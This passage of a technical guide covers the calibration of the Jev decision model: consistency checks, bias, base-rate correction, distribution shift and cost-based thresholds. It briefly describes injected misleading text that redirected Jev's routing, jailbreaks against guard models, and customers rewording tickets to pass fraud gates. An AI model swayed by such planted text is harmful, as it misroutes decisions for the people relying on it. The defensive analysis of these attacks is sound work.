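| Negation | "The policy entitles this customer to a refund now" and "It is false that the policy entitles this customer to a refund now" | the two probabilities sum to 1 |
| Order | the same options in a different order | each option keeps its probability |
| Question type | a yes/no question, and a choice between "yes" and "no" | both give the same probability of yes |
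| Inclusion | "mentions a lawyer" and "mentions a lawyer or a regulator" | the second probability is at least as high |
| Splitting | "billing", then "refunds" and "invoices" in its place | the parts sum to the whole |

Repeating a test shows how much the scores vary when the input stays the same. Even identical inputs don't always get the same answer, although @IT's *ハルシネーション排除、最大200倍高速* (2026) relays a claim by TypeSafe that Jev is guaranteed to answer similar inputs consistently. Tang and Zheng cite one test in which 4 of 510 labels changed on an exact repeat, and another in which at most 1.33% of decisions changed between two runs on 300 questions. These small numbers include only changes in the chosen answer. A refund score could move from 0.96 to 0.94, and cross the shop's threshold, without the answer changing.

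Rounding also causes small mismatches. With the two-decimal values that *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* measured, each probability can be off by up to 0.005, so the probabilities of a statement and its negation can add up to 0.99 or 1.01 from rounding alone. The error can be larger for long lists. If 100 unlikely options each have a probability of 0.004, they all round to 0, and the total falls by 0.40.

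The negation has to be exact. "Does the policy refuse this customer a refund?" isn't the opposite of "Does the policy entitle this customer to a refund?", because the policy may not cover the case at all. The probability of "yes" can then be low for both questions without any inconsistency.

A failed negation check gives a lower bound on the calibration error. Suppose that over 1,000 tickets, the average probability is 0.60 for a statement and 0.58 for its negation. The true shares sum to 1, but these averages sum to 1.18, so the model overstates at least one of them by 0.09 or more. If it overstates both equally, perhaps because it is biased toward answering yes, the statement's true share is (0.60 + 1 − 0.58) / 2, or 0.51. If only one average is wrong, the true share is either 0.60 or 0.42, and labels are needed to tell which.

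These checks are easy to run on Jev because a developer can send a question and its negation in one request. Jev evaluates them separately, so the first answer can't affect the second.

### Why yes/no and choice questions disagree

A yes/no question and a choice question ask the same thing when there are exactly two possible answers, but not when there are three teams to choose from. The choice question then asks which team fits best, while three yes/no questions ask whether each team fits. The headphones ticket concerns both a payment and a parcel, so billing and shipping could both fit.

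Molas cites Distil Labs' comparison of two question types and asks what "calibrated probabilities" can mean if they depend on the type. Part of the answer is that the two types often describe different events, so a model can be calibrated on both and still return different probabilities. This doesn't explain the difference when only one answer can be right.

For such cases, Tang and Zheng report a promising result from one workload, a simulation of experiments on a population. Asking one yes/no question per option and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 gave much better calibration than a choice question did. If the shop gets 0.80 for billing, 0.30 for shipping and 0.02 for technical, it divides each by their sum, 1.12, to get 0.71, 0.27 and 0.02.

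This seems to conflict with the large benchmark by Deußer and colleagues, where Jev's calibration was worst when one request contained many yes/no questions. The rescaling may explain the difference. In that benchmark, Jev's probabilities of yes were far too high on average, and dividing by the sum removes an excess that affects all options in the same proportion. Rescaling only makes sense when exactly one option is right, and it discards the original sum, which is useful information. A sum of 0.15 suggests that no team fits, and a sum of 1.70 suggests that the teams overlap.

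### The fair coin

Molas links to posts on X in which the user shreyshahi claims that Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 probability of landing heads. Molas writes that the prompt included the true probability, but he doesn't quote the prompt or give the question type or the number of requests, so his account isn't enough to repeat the test.

The missing details matter because several faults could produce the same number. If the request was a choice between heads and tails, Jev may favour whichever option comes first, or it may favour the word "heads" because it is a more common answer to this question than "tails". Listing tails first would show which, because the probability of heads would fall to 0.08 if its position was responsible and stay at 0.92 if the word was. If the request was a yes/no question, Jev may lean toward yes. To test this, the developer would ask about tails as well. If both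 answers were 0.92, they would sum to 1.84 instead of 1, which would point to a lean toward yes.

The die test has the same ambiguity. Jev chose face 1 in all 400 trials, and 1 is both the usual first item on a list and a distinctive label.

Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so a model could give this coin 0.92 and still be right on 92% of all the answers it scores at 0.92. The coin is useful because nobody needs labels to know the right probability. The error on this request was 0.42, and no further information about the coin could justify it. This refutes any claim that Jev always reports a probability stated in its input. It doesn't show how often Jev makes such errors or whether it makes them on refund tickets, and sending the same prompt a thousand times wouldn't show either.

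### Position and label bias

Researchers knew about these faults in text-writing models long before Jev. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a few solved examples before each question. When the examples were four film reviews, changing only their order moved accuracy from about 54% to 93%. GPT-3 favoured answers that were frequent among the examples, answers that came near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training text.

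"Calibrate Before Use" corrects for GPT-3's bias toward certain answers by first replacing the input with something empty, such as "N/A", and recording the probability of each answer. If GPT-3 gives "positive" 0.70 and "negative" 0.30 for "N/A", the method divides later probabilities by those values and rescales them to sum to 1. A real review that also got 0.70 and 0.30 would then come out at 0.50 each. The method assumes that an empty input should give every answer the same probability, which is wrong for a shop where 60% of tickets belong to billing.

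*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 language models on multiple-choice questions. Moving the right answer to a different letter changed how often the models chose it. The paper attributes this mainly to the models giving tokens such as "A" extra probability before taking the content into account. The position of an option mattered less.

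The *AnyJev Technical Report* showed in 2026 that ordinary models still have this problem. A decision model with a trained readout should avoid part of it because it scores the options directly instead of producing the letter "A". For the same reason, the spelling and length of a label no longer matter.

The order of the options could still matter. If Jev is a causal transformer, as Hume infers, it can use the first option when processing the second but not the reverse, so it processes the two differently before the readout scores them. Training on shuffled lists could teach it to compensate, but TypeSafe hasn't published its training data.

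A readout also can't remove the influence of an option's name, because the name's meaning is part of what it scores. In Jev's request format, each option of a choice question has a short name and a definition. PromptQL's *How Can Jev Route Customer Support Issues to Teams?* cites a study that found that decision models, including Jev, can follow the name even when the definition differs. If a shop's "growth" team handles refunds, for example, Jev might send it sales enquiries. PromptQL recommends descriptive, distinct names and warns against ones like "team-2". A developer can test for the problem by swapping two teams' names, leaving the definitions in place, and checking whether the probabilities follow the definitions, as they should.

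Earlier answers may also still influence the probability. If the state includes an agent's log and the last ten tickets all went to billing, the log resembles the solved examples that biased GPT-3.

Testing every order of the options is impractical for long lists, since ten options have more than 3.6 million orders. Rotating the list is enough to put each option in each position once. With three teams, that takes three questions in one request. If billing gets 0.78 in first place, 0.66 in second and 0.63 in third, the average is 0.69. Only the first score passes a threshold of 0.75, so with a single question, whether a person sees the ticket would depend only on the order.

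Shuffling the options also reveals any general bias toward one position. If the shop randomly shuffles the order of three teams for each of 1,000 tickets, an unbiased model should choose the first position about 333 times, even if it often chooses the wrong team. The standard error is about 15, so 400 choices of the first position would be very unlikely by chance. A developer who fixes the order without running this test will get stable scores that contain the same bias every time.

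### TypeSafe's list of weaknesses

TypeSafe publishes a page on what it calls "jaggedness", meaning uneven performance across tasks. According to Tech Trenches, the list for Jev 1.13 includes counting, questions that take several inferences, and a tendency to drift as irrelevant material builds up in the state. These weaknesses are a bigger problem for an agent if confidence doesn't fall along with accuracy.

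Confidence generally drops on tasks where accuracy is lower, but by too little. If a model is overconfident throughout a dataset, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. This is roughly true of Jev on two tasks in the benchmark by Deußer and colleagues, so its average confidence works out to about 0.98 on the film reviews and 0.86 on the emotion task. Its confidence was only about 12 points lower on the emotion task, although its accuracy was 38 points lower.

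It is safest not to rely on the score for counting. Code can check the message history to see whether this is the headphones customer's third message. PromptQL gives similar advice about anything a system already holds, such as a customer's account tier. When the count exists only in the text, a developer can easily make labeled examples to test the score. They can generate 300 messages that each mention between two and ten returned items, ask Jev whether there are more than five, and see whether its probabilities move toward 0.5 as it starts to make mistakes.

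The best evidence on questions with several inferences is the test on random logical formulas, where Jev's scores hardly varied with the right answer. This is an extreme case, but a refund decision could also require Jev to find the delivery date, add 30 days, account for a holiday extension and compare the result with the return date. Code can do the addition and comparison, leaving Jev to decide only whether the extension covers the product.

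Irrelevant text is harder to avoid, because an agent's state tends to grow as it works. TypeSafe AI (2026) writes in *Jev: For the builders AND dreamers*, its announcement of version 1.14, that it limited input length because Jev is less reliable on longer inputs. Developers can now lift the limit with an experimental setting, but TypeSafe advises against using it in production. A developer can measure the effect of irrelevant text without labels by adding a customer's unrelated orders from last year to the state and checking whether the refund score changes.

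A related test used misleading text, which is a harder case than clutter. In an evaluation that Tech Trenches describes, an added sentence claimed that a support lead had already decided where the ticket should go. It changed Jev's routing 65% of the time, and confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.62. Tech Trenches considers this drop too small, but that depends on the threshold. A company that requires 0.95 would send a ticket with a score of 0.62 to a person, while one that requires 0.5 would misroute it. If 0.62 is an average, some misrouted tickets may have scored much higher.

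Jev also has trouble with languages other than English and with images. On the mostly African-language dataset in Deußer and colleagues' benchmark, the same addition as above gives an average confidence of about 0.80 at an accuracy of 64%. TypeSafe expected version 1.14 to improve most on languages. It also warns that every model does worse on images than on text, and recommends breaking questions about images into the simplest possible parts.

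### Splitting "Is this command safe?"

TypeSafe AI gives the same advice for text. Each question should be one that a knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds, and code should combine the answers. This approach reduced false alarms in the shell-command test.

Suppose a coding agent proposes to run `rm -rf build && ./deploy.sh`, which deletes a folder and then starts a script. "Is this command safe?" is a poor question because "safe" could refer to lost files, leaked data or a broken website, and two careful engineers could disagree about the answer. If they do, it isn't clear what frequency a score of 0.88 should match. Three narrower questions have answers that somebody could check afterwards:

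- `deletes`: Does `command` delete or overwrite anything outside the `build` folder?
- `sends`: Does `command` send data to a machine outside the company?
- `live`: Does `command` change a system that customers are using?

The code might combine them like this:

```
highest = max(deletes, sends, live)
if highest <= 0.05:
    run(command)
elif highest >= 0.95:
    block(command)
else:
    ask_person()
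```

The three harms aren't independent, so multiplying the probabilities that each is absent doesn't give a valid probability of safety. All three depend on what `deploy.sh` does, and a script that does one of these things may well do the others. If the state doesn't include the script, Jev's answer to every question depends on a guess about the script's contents. So if each harm has a probability of 0.10, the probability of safety isn't necessarily 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.73.

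Evaluating questions in isolation doesn't make their answers independent. It only means that Jev doesn't use one answer to work out another. If the three harms always occur together, the probability of at least one is 0.10. If they never occur together, it is 0.30. The three scores are compatible with any value in between:

```
highest of the three  <=  P(at least one harm)  <=  sum of the three
```

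The probability of both harms is the probability of the first times the probability of the second *given the first*. A developer could try to get the second number by asking, "If this command deletes files outside `build`, does it also send data outside the company?" But the added condition makes the question harder, and Jev's scores are least reliable on harder questions.

The upper limit is more useful because it holds however the harms are related. In the code above, three scores of 0.05 allow a total risk of up to 0.15 if the scores are calibrated. To keep the total below 0.05, the developer could require each score to be 0.01 or less. With ordinary rounding, a score of 0.01 could have been almost 0.015 before it was rounded, so the total would still be under 0.045.

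Splitting the question also has a drawback, because the code then checks only for the harms on the list. A command that rents 500 servers could pass all three questions. The developer can keep "Is this command safe?" as a fourth question. A low score on it would send the command to a person, but a high score would not override the other three.

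## What happens when the inputs change after testing

A test shows how well a model's confidence scores match its accuracy on the cases tested. A shop that checks 1,000 tickets in October may start selling in Poland in November, shorten its return period in December and receive many false claims in January. Even though the question and the options stay the same, answers scored 0.95 may no longer be right as often as they were in October.

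### Can one model be calibrated for every customer?

Molas argued on 23 September 2026, eight days after Jev's release, that Jev's probabilities can't be right for everyone who uses it. Two companies can define spam the same way and still receive different mail. If both send Jev the same message and question, they get the same probability, even if such messages are spam more often at one company than at the other. Training may have calibrated Jev on TypeSafe's own data, but that doesn't make it calibrated on a customer's data. PromptQL's *How Does Jev Handle Governance and Human Review?* reports that every account uses the same weights and that TypeSafe doesn't fine-tune Jev on customer data, which supports Molas's premise.

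The problem can cause large errors. Suppose customers of two shops write "My order never arrived, please refund me", and the state contains nothing else. One shop makes furniture to order and delivers slowly, so only 20% of these customers are due a refund. The other promises next-day delivery, so 70% are due one. Whatever score Jev returns for this message, its errors at the two shops add up to at least 50 points. Even the best compromise, 0.45, is off by 25 points at each shop. Errors on other messages with the same score could cancel these out by chance, but this isn't guaranteed.

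The argument works only if the input omits the difference between the shops. If each shop includes the order date, the promised delivery time and its refund policy, the two requests are no longer identical, and Jev can score them differently. A model that returned the true probability for every possible input would be calibrated for both shops, even if their mixes of tickets differed, as long as the same input had the same chance of a refund at each. Molas's title, *Jev can't be calibrated*, is therefore too strong, though in the text he claims only that calibration can't hold in general.

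Molas's argument is stronger in practice than in the ideal case, because no real model returns the true probability for every input. Suppose that among tickets scored 0.80, Jev is right on 90% of the English ones and 70% of the Spanish ones. With equal numbers of each, it is right on 80% and looks perfectly calibrated. If the Spanish share grows to 80%, it is right on only 74%, although nothing about the tickets in either language has changed.

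Describing the setting in the state may help. The furniture shop could add that deliveries normally take eight weeks, or that about 20% of such complaints lead to a refund. Molas's report of the fair coin makes it doubtful that Jev uses a stated frequency properly. A developer can test this by sending the same tickets with different stated frequencies and checking whether the scores move in the right direction and by enough.

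TypeSafe AI doesn't appear to have replied to Molas in public. Its announcement of version 1.14 doesn't mention him, but in it the company advises developers to trust their own experiments over its internal measurements, which is close to his advice. The launch post, as Islam quotes it, uses the predictions of the largest external models as "reference probabilities". If those models get the same input as Jev, they have no more information about the furniture shop than it does, so agreement with them can't answer the objection.

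### Four kinds of change

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a model is tested on and the cases it handles in use. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained in San Francisco and then driven in snow in Boston. Engineers who know about the move can prepare for the snow, but not for changes they haven't thought of. A model that was well calibrated in the laboratory isn't guaranteed to stay well calibrated when those changes occur.

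Four kinds of change do different damage to a decision step's ranking (whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones) and calibration.

| Change | Example | Ranking | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of input | tickets in Polish, or about a new product | holds up if the model understands the new text | usually overconfident where accuracy drops |
| New base rate | half the test tickets were fraudulent, but only 2% of real ones are | unchanged if each class of ticket looks as it did before | wrong by an amount the developer can calculate |
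| New meaning of the label | the return period drops from 30 days to 14 | worse on the tickets the new rule affects | wrong on those tickets, by any amount |
| No option fits | a job application arrives at the support desk | no correct order of the options exists | any confident answer is wrong |

Terms vary. *What Is Model Drift?*, an IBM explainer (Holdsworth, Belcic and Stryker, 2024), uses "data drift" for new kinds of input and "concept drift" for a changed relation between the input and the right answer. It also uses "upstream data change" for changes to the systems that supply the data. If the shop's order database starts writing dates with the day first, Jev may read 4 October as 10 April and treat the headphones as returned months too late. The customer's message is unchanged, so the ticket looks normal to anyone who reads only the message.

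A change in what a label means is the hardest change to notice, because the tickets stay the same. When the shop cuts its return period to 14 days, a customer who returns something after 20 days goes from almost certainly being due a refund to almost certainly not being due one. A decision model has an advantage over a conventional classifier here, because the developer can put the new policy in the state instead of collecting new training examples. But somebody has to remember to update the state, and the labels from the old test no longer apply to the affected tickets.

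*Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, the study of Texas crash reports, shows how much results depend on what a label means, even when the text stays the same. Rafe and Das compared Jev's answers with the coded fields on the police form and with people's readings of the officer's written account. Agreement with the coded fields was lower by a median of 0.26 in kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For example, an officer may write that the driver fell asleep but leave the matching field blank, so Jev's "yes" agrees with the account but not the form. A developer who tested against one of these labels and then used the scores to predict the other would get badly wrong probabilities, even though the model hadn't changed.

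### Correcting for a new base rate

A change of base rate is the easiest of the four to underestimate. Developers often test a fraud check on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest tickets, because a random sample would contain too few frauds to be useful. In use, perhaps 2% of tickets are fraudulent, so the same score usually indicates a much lower chance of fraud than it did in the test.

The correction follows from Bayes' theorem, and it is simplest in odds, meaning the probability of fraud divided by the probability of no fraud. For tickets with a given score,

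```
odds of fraud  =  Pr(score | fraud) / Pr(score | honest)  ×  base-rate odds
```

The ratio on the right compares how often fraudulent and honest tickets get this score. If fraudulent tickets in use look like the fraudulent tickets in the test, and honest ones look like the honest ones, this ratio stays the same. Only the base-rate odds change, so

```
new odds  =  old odds  ×  (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)
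```

Take a score of 0.70 that was right 70% of the time at a base rate of 50%. The old odds are 0.70 / 0.30, or 2.33. The base-rate odds fall from 1 to 0.02 / 0.98, or 0.0204. The new odds are 2.33 × 0.0204 = 0.0476, which is a probability of about 4.5%. Higher scores also fall a long way:

| Share fraudulent in the test, at a 50% base rate | Share at a 10% base rate | Share at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|
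| 0.70 | 21% | 4.5% |
| 0.95 | 68% | 28% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 67% |

Counting tickets gives the same answer. Suppose 95 of the 500 fraudulent tickets in the test (19%) and 5 of the 500 honest ones (1%) scored 0.95. Among 10,000 real tickets, 200 are fraudulent and 9,800 are honest, so 38 fraudulent tickets and 98 honest ones get this score. Only 28% of these 136 tickets are fraudulent, and a shop that blocked them all would block 98 honest customers.

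The model still tells fraudulent tickets from honest ones as well as before. A randomly chosen fraudulent ticket is as likely as before to outscore a randomly chosen honest one, because that comparison doesn't depend on how many there are of each. But the share of alarms that are true changes. Husain and Saha set a minimum of 80% for both precision (the share of flagged logs that contain a failure) and recall (the share of failures that the model flags). If a test has 50 failures and 50 good logs, a model that just meets both minimums flags 40 of the failures and 10 of the good logs. If only 10 of every 100 logs are failures, the same model at the same threshold flags 8 failures and 18 good logs, so its precision is 31%.

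For a choice question, the developer multiplies each option's probability by the option's new share of tickets divided by its old share, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a strike at the parcel company raises shipping's share from 30% to 60%, while billing falls from 50% to 25% and technical from 20% to 15%. A ticket with probabilities of 0.60 for billing, 0.30 for shipping and 0.10 for technical now gets 0.31, 0.62 and 0.08, so the most likely team changes from billing to shipping.

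The correction can fail in the strike example because shipping tickets will now mention the strike. They no longer look like the old shipping tickets, so the assumption behind the formula doesn't hold. A new type of fraud can break the assumption in the same way. A test set can also break it from the start. If the honest tickets in the test set were all ones that a reviewer had found suspicious, ordinary honest tickets will mostly score lower than those did, and the correction will overstate the share of false alarms.

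There are practical limits as well:

- The developer has to know the base rate at which the scores were right. A developer who has tested Jev knows it for that test. For Jev as delivered, nobody outside TypeSafe knows what mix of cases its scores fit.
- If the state already mentions that 2% of tickets are fraudulent and the model takes this into account, applying the formula counts the base rate twice.
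- Multiplying can't repair a score of exactly 0, which Jev sometimes gives to the right category. Islam points out that neither a threshold nor a fallback to the second choice recovers these cases.
- Two decimals are too few for rare events. At a 2% base rate, a ticket needs an original score of about 0.999 to have a 95% chance of fraud. If Jev rounds in the ordinary way, a score of 1.00 could stand for 0.995, which the correction turns into 80%.

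Rafe and Das found the rounding problem at the bottom of the scale too. For several rare circumstances in the crash reports, the lowest step on Jev's scale was above the base rate, so some calibration error would remain however much the ranking improved. Jev's scores also overstated how common the events were until Rafe and Das corrected them against human labels. This fits their finding that the scores weren't extreme enough, because most true probabilities for a rare event are near 0, and scores pulled toward the middle are too high.

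### What happened to calibration in tests

In the standard early study, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues compared several ways of getting probabilities from neural networks on images, text and advertising clicks, then changed the inputs. They distorted photographs with blur, noise and other effects at five levels of severity. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased, whichever method they used. Good calibration in tests on the original images didn't reliably predict good calibration on the distorted ones. Rescaling the confidence scores to fit the original data worked well on that data but lost much of its advantage under heavy distortion.

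Language-model classifiers showed the same weakness in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020). RoBERTa, a model from the generation before chatbots, was trained to pick the sensible ending to a short description. On new questions from the same dataset, it was right 82% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On a harder dataset of the same type, accuracy fell to 42% and the ECE rose to 0.12. Average confidence fell by about 30 points, while accuracy fell by 40. A drop in average confidence can therefore be a useful warning even when the scores are no longer well calibrated.

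Safety filters are closer to the gates that agents use. A guard model reads a user's request or a chatbot's reply and decides whether it is harmful. Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. The models tended to be overconfident, and their calibration was notably poor on jailbreaks, requests written to get around a model's restrictions. Results also depended on which model had written the replies under review. This matters for agents because if the shop replaces the model that writes its replies and proposes its refunds, the gate that checks those proposals gets a new kind of input, even though the gate itself hasn't changed.

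The evidence on decision models from 2026 is less direct. Rafe and Das ran two frontier language models on the same human-labelled crash reports as Jev. One was calibrated as delivered, while Jev and the other frontier model weren't, so neither type of model has a general advantage. Jev also had a high ECE on the mostly African-language dataset in the benchmark by Deußer and colleagues, which suggests that its scores might be poorly calibrated when a shop expands into a language it handles badly. But these tests compare different tasks or models, and a developer would most like to know what happens in a single workflow before and after a change.

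The older studies are also hard to apply here because Ovadia and colleagues knew exactly which images their networks had learned from, and so which were unfamiliar. The shop's test included no Polish refund tickets, but outsiders can't tell whether Jev saw any in training. The shop needs labelled Polish tickets to find out how well the scores hold up.

### When none of the options is right

Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, ran a small test of how Laya handles documents that fit none of its listed domains. It first gave Laya four domains (legal, medical, finance and technology) and documents that belonged to them. A legal document scored 0.826 for "legal". Thoughtworks then added cooking recipes and a poem, which fell below the confidence threshold, so the code marked them as uncategorized.

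This is the behaviour a developer wants, but the evidence is weak. Thoughtworks doesn't give the scores for the recipes and the poem or say how many there were, and a poem is very different from a contract. In a second test with six technical documents and a threshold of 0.55, Laya scored its five correct answers between 0.553 and 0.664, so the lowest cleared the threshold by only 0.003. The sixth document, about insurance, belonged to one of the categories, but Laya got it wrong with a score of 0.106, so a low score doesn't always mean that a document falls outside the categories.

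Softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores for the options into probabilities, doesn't guarantee a low top probability for an input that fits none of the options, such as a poem. It depends only on the differences between the scores. If a contract gets raw scores of 8 for legal and 6 for each of the other three domains, legal has a probability of 0.71. If a recipe gets −4 for finance, because it mentions prices, and −6 for each of the other three, finance also has a probability of 0.71. The raw scores show that nothing fits the recipe, but softmax discards that information. For an input like this, the top probability is low only if all the options fit about equally badly.

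Unfamiliar inputs often get lower confidence scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found this for several kinds of neural network in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. But when they fed random noise to a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Unfamiliar inputs that resemble one of the available options are a bigger danger than noise. For example, a report of a stolen credit card looks a lot like a billing question, so a support agent without a fraud option could send it to billing with high confidence.

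A "none of these" option is the obvious remedy. If it gets a raw score of 1 in the example above, it takes 99% of the probability for the recipe and almost none for the contract, which restores the distinction that softmax removed. Rudner and Toner explain that such an option is hard to build into a conventional classifier. A postcode reader can't learn to recognize "none of the above" because its makers don't have examples of everything that might turn up, such as a squashed insect on the envelope. This should be easier for decision models, which read a description of each option and don't need to have seen it in training. But nobody can test them on every possible input, and a vague "none of these" may attract difficult billing tickets along with the job applications.

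A developer can measure both effects with a few hundred tickets, including some chosen because they fit no team. Suppose "none of these" catches 90% of the tickets that fit no team and wrongly takes 3% of the rest. If 1% of real tickets fit no team, then out of every 10,000 tickets the option will receive 90 correctly and 297 by mistake. Those mistakes are acceptable if a person reads the tickets, but not if the code deletes them.

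Another way is to ask a separate yes/no question, such as "Is this message about a payment, a delivery or a technical fault?" The answer then has its own probability, which isn't shared with the three teams. The teams' probabilities also stay as they were in the last test, whereas a fourth option takes a share from them.

### Text written to influence the score

Most changes in the inputs have nothing to do with the model, but some people tailor their text because they know software will score it. Holdsworth and colleagues note that spammers have kept adapting as filters improved.

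When dishonest customers reword their tickets to look honest, fraudulent tickets no longer resemble those in the test, which breaks the assumption behind the base-rate correction. The resulting errors also occur at high scores, where the code acts without a person. Suppose 1,000 tickets a month score above 0.95 for "refund due", and 980 of those refunds are right. If dishonest customers add 100 tickets worded well enough to pass, the share of correct refunds falls from 98% to 89% (980 of 1,100). The model's ECE over all tickets might barely change. Ranking also gets worse, because these false claims now outscore many honest ones.

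Calibration on ordinary tickets doesn't predict how a model scores tickets like these, just as the guard models' results on ordinary requests didn't hold for jailbreaks. Because every account uses the same weights, wording that works against one shop may well work against others.

A higher threshold helps less than it would against ordinary errors, because the customers writing these tickets are trying to get a high score. It is safer to base the decision on records the customer can't change. Code can check whether the parcel arrived at the warehouse and limit the size of the refund that any score can trigger.

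### New versions of the model

The model can change even when the inputs stay the same. TypeSafe first released version 1.14.0 as `jev-preview` and announced that `jev-latest` would switch to it a week later. After such a switch, code that calls `jev-latest` gets a different model even if nobody has edited the code. Using `jev-latest` is an easy mistake to make because the name appears in TypeSafe's quickstart example, as reproduced in the unofficial Japanese guide *Jev 図解ガイド*.

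TypeSafe AI writes that new versions should generally be strict improvements, and describes this one as slightly better at most things, although it did worse than 1.13 on some of the medical datasets. Even a real improvement can disrupt a workflow. Suppose the old version scored easy refund tickets at 0.97 but was right on only 93% of them, and the new version corrects this by scoring them at 0.93. The new version is better calibrated, but if the shop's threshold for automatic refunds is 0.95, every one of those tickets now goes to a person. If a new version instead scores tickets higher than the old one did, more refunds go through without review, which is more dangerous because nobody complains when the review queue gets shorter.

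The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Why model calibration matters and how to achieve it* (2021) presents calibration as a solution to this problem. If a score of 0.95 always means a 95% chance of being correct, a team can replace a model without adjusting the software around it. This only works if both models are calibrated on the shop's own tickets.

The meaning of a field could also change. The quickstart example gives probabilities of 0.840, 0.159 and 0.001 with a confidence of 0.596, which is close to one minus normalized entropy (0.59). Brom's formula for Jev's confidence field would give 0.76, and the result of Spring's live run was closer to Brom's formula than to the entropy one. The example also has three decimals where Rafe and Das found two. TypeSafe may have changed the calculation between versions, or the example may be out of date. With a threshold of 0.70 on this field,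 the ticket would go to a person under the entropy formula and straight to a team under Brom's.

Developers can avoid unexpected model changes by requesting a numbered version such as `jev-1.13.0`. PromptQL lists this among the tasks that Jev leaves to its users, along with approving any change to a question's wording. Fixing the version only postpones the need to recheck the threshold, because TypeSafe intends to give 60 days' notice before retiring 1.13.0 and 30 days' notice before retiring 1.14.0. A shop using 1.14.0 that needs several hundred labelled tickets for this check would have about a month to collect them. Running the old and new versions on the same tickets reduces the effort, since people can start with the tickets whose two scores fall on different sides of the threshold.

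## Setting a threshold for acting or escalating

The 0.95 in the shop's refund code was a guess. A better threshold starts from what a mistake costs and what it costs to avoid one. Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop $50, while sending a ticket to a person costs $2 and always leads to the right decision. If p is the probability that the refund is due, paying it without review costs 50 × (1 − p) dollars on average. That is less than $2 only when p is above 0.96:

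```
act if   (1 − p) × cost of a wrong action  <  cost of escalating
         p  >  1 − 2/50  =  0.96
```

The rule is much older than decision models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may decline to classify a case. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits him with the cost-based version.

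Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known, but the shop has only the model's scores. If answers scored 0.96 are right 90% of the time, acting on them costs an average of $5 a ticket, $3 more than escalating. At least 96% of the answers must be right to justify acting on them, so the shop needs labelled tickets to find out whether any score meets that minimum and, if so, whether it is 0.96 or something higher, such as 0.99.

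The costs also vary from ticket to ticket. If a wrong refund costs the shop the value of the order, the threshold is 0.90 for a $20 order and 0.998 for a $1,000 one. Jev's two-decimal scores are too coarse to apply the second threshold. The threshold also depends on how often reviewers make mistakes. If they get 3% of their tickets wrong and each mistake costs $50, escalating a ticket costs $3.50 on average, and the threshold falls to 0.93.

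### False approvals and false refusals

The shop's code also refuses refunds, and a wrong refusal may cost more than a wrong payment. Say that a customer who is wrongly refused disputes the charge and never comes back, which costs the shop $200. The average cost of each action is then:

| Probability that a refund is due | Approve | Refuse | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | $1.50 | $194 | $2 |
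| 0.50 | $25 | $100 | $2 |
| 0.03 | $48.50 | $6 | $2 |

Approving is still cheapest above 0.96, but refusing is cheapest only below 2/200, or 0.01. The shop's original code refused at 0.05 or less, so it would have refused the ticket in the last row, which costs three times as much as asking a person.

Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) treat rejection as a third decision beside yes and no, and give the example of a tumour diagnosis that is too doubtful to make without an expert. Here that third decision is escalation, and with these costs it is worthwhile only if it costs no more than $40. If nobody is available to review tickets, the best single cut-off is 50 / (50 + 200), so the shop should pay any refund that is more than 20% likely to be due.

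Two error rates matter when setting a threshold, the share of sensitive items missed and the share of clean items flagged, and overall accuracy doesn't show either. Snowflake, a data company that sells its own decision model, recommends a separate limit for each in *Choosing the Right Jev-Class Model for Your SQL Pipeline*. On 3,000 synthetic items, Jev caught 98.80% of the sensitive ones but flagged 17.87% of the clean ones, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 caught 99.96% and flagged 0.80%. At those rates, 10,000 records with 1,000 sensitive ones would produce about 1,608 false flags from Jev and 72 from Opus. At $2 a review, checking them would cost $3,216 for Jev and $144 for Opus, a difference that could easily outweigh Jev's lower price per call.

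### Why thresholds in tutorials don't carry over

Tutorial code needs some threshold value. Understanding AI uses 0.8 for a spam filter, Tom's Hardware uses 85% for a refund request, and Copes uses 0.9 for a sponsor's message. PromptQL reports that TypeSafe suggests starting with automatic action above 0.9 and human review below 0.5, which leaves the developer to decide what happens in between. LenserFight's *Classifier*, the documentation for a workflow tool, sets a default of 0.5 and advises users to test it. *Tuning Confidence Thresholds*, from Nyckel, which sells classifiers, at least ties its suggestions to how serious an error would be.

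If the scores are calibrated and escalation always works, each threshold implies how many times more a mistake costs than an escalation:

| Threshold | Where it appears | Implied cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | LenserFight's default | 2 escalations |
| 0.8 | Understanding AI, spam | 5 escalations |
| 0.85 | Tom's Hardware, refunds; Nyckel, ticket routing | 6.7 escalations |
| 0.9 | Copes, sponsor messages | 10 escalations |
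| 0.95 | Nyckel, medical triage and fraud | 20 escalations |

In the shop's example, a mistake costs as much as 25 escalations, so every threshold in the table is too low for the shop. The same score can also mean a different chance of being right on different tasks. Jev's scores were too low on Texas crash reports and too high on bank messages. A change in the base rate also changes the chance that a decision with a given score is right.

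The question type matters because it may change which field the code reads. If Brom's formula for Jev's confidence field is right, a threshold of 0.9 on that field requires a top probability of 0.95 when there are two options and 0.91 when there are ten. Adding options would therefore lower the top probability needed to pass, even if the threshold stayed at 0.9.

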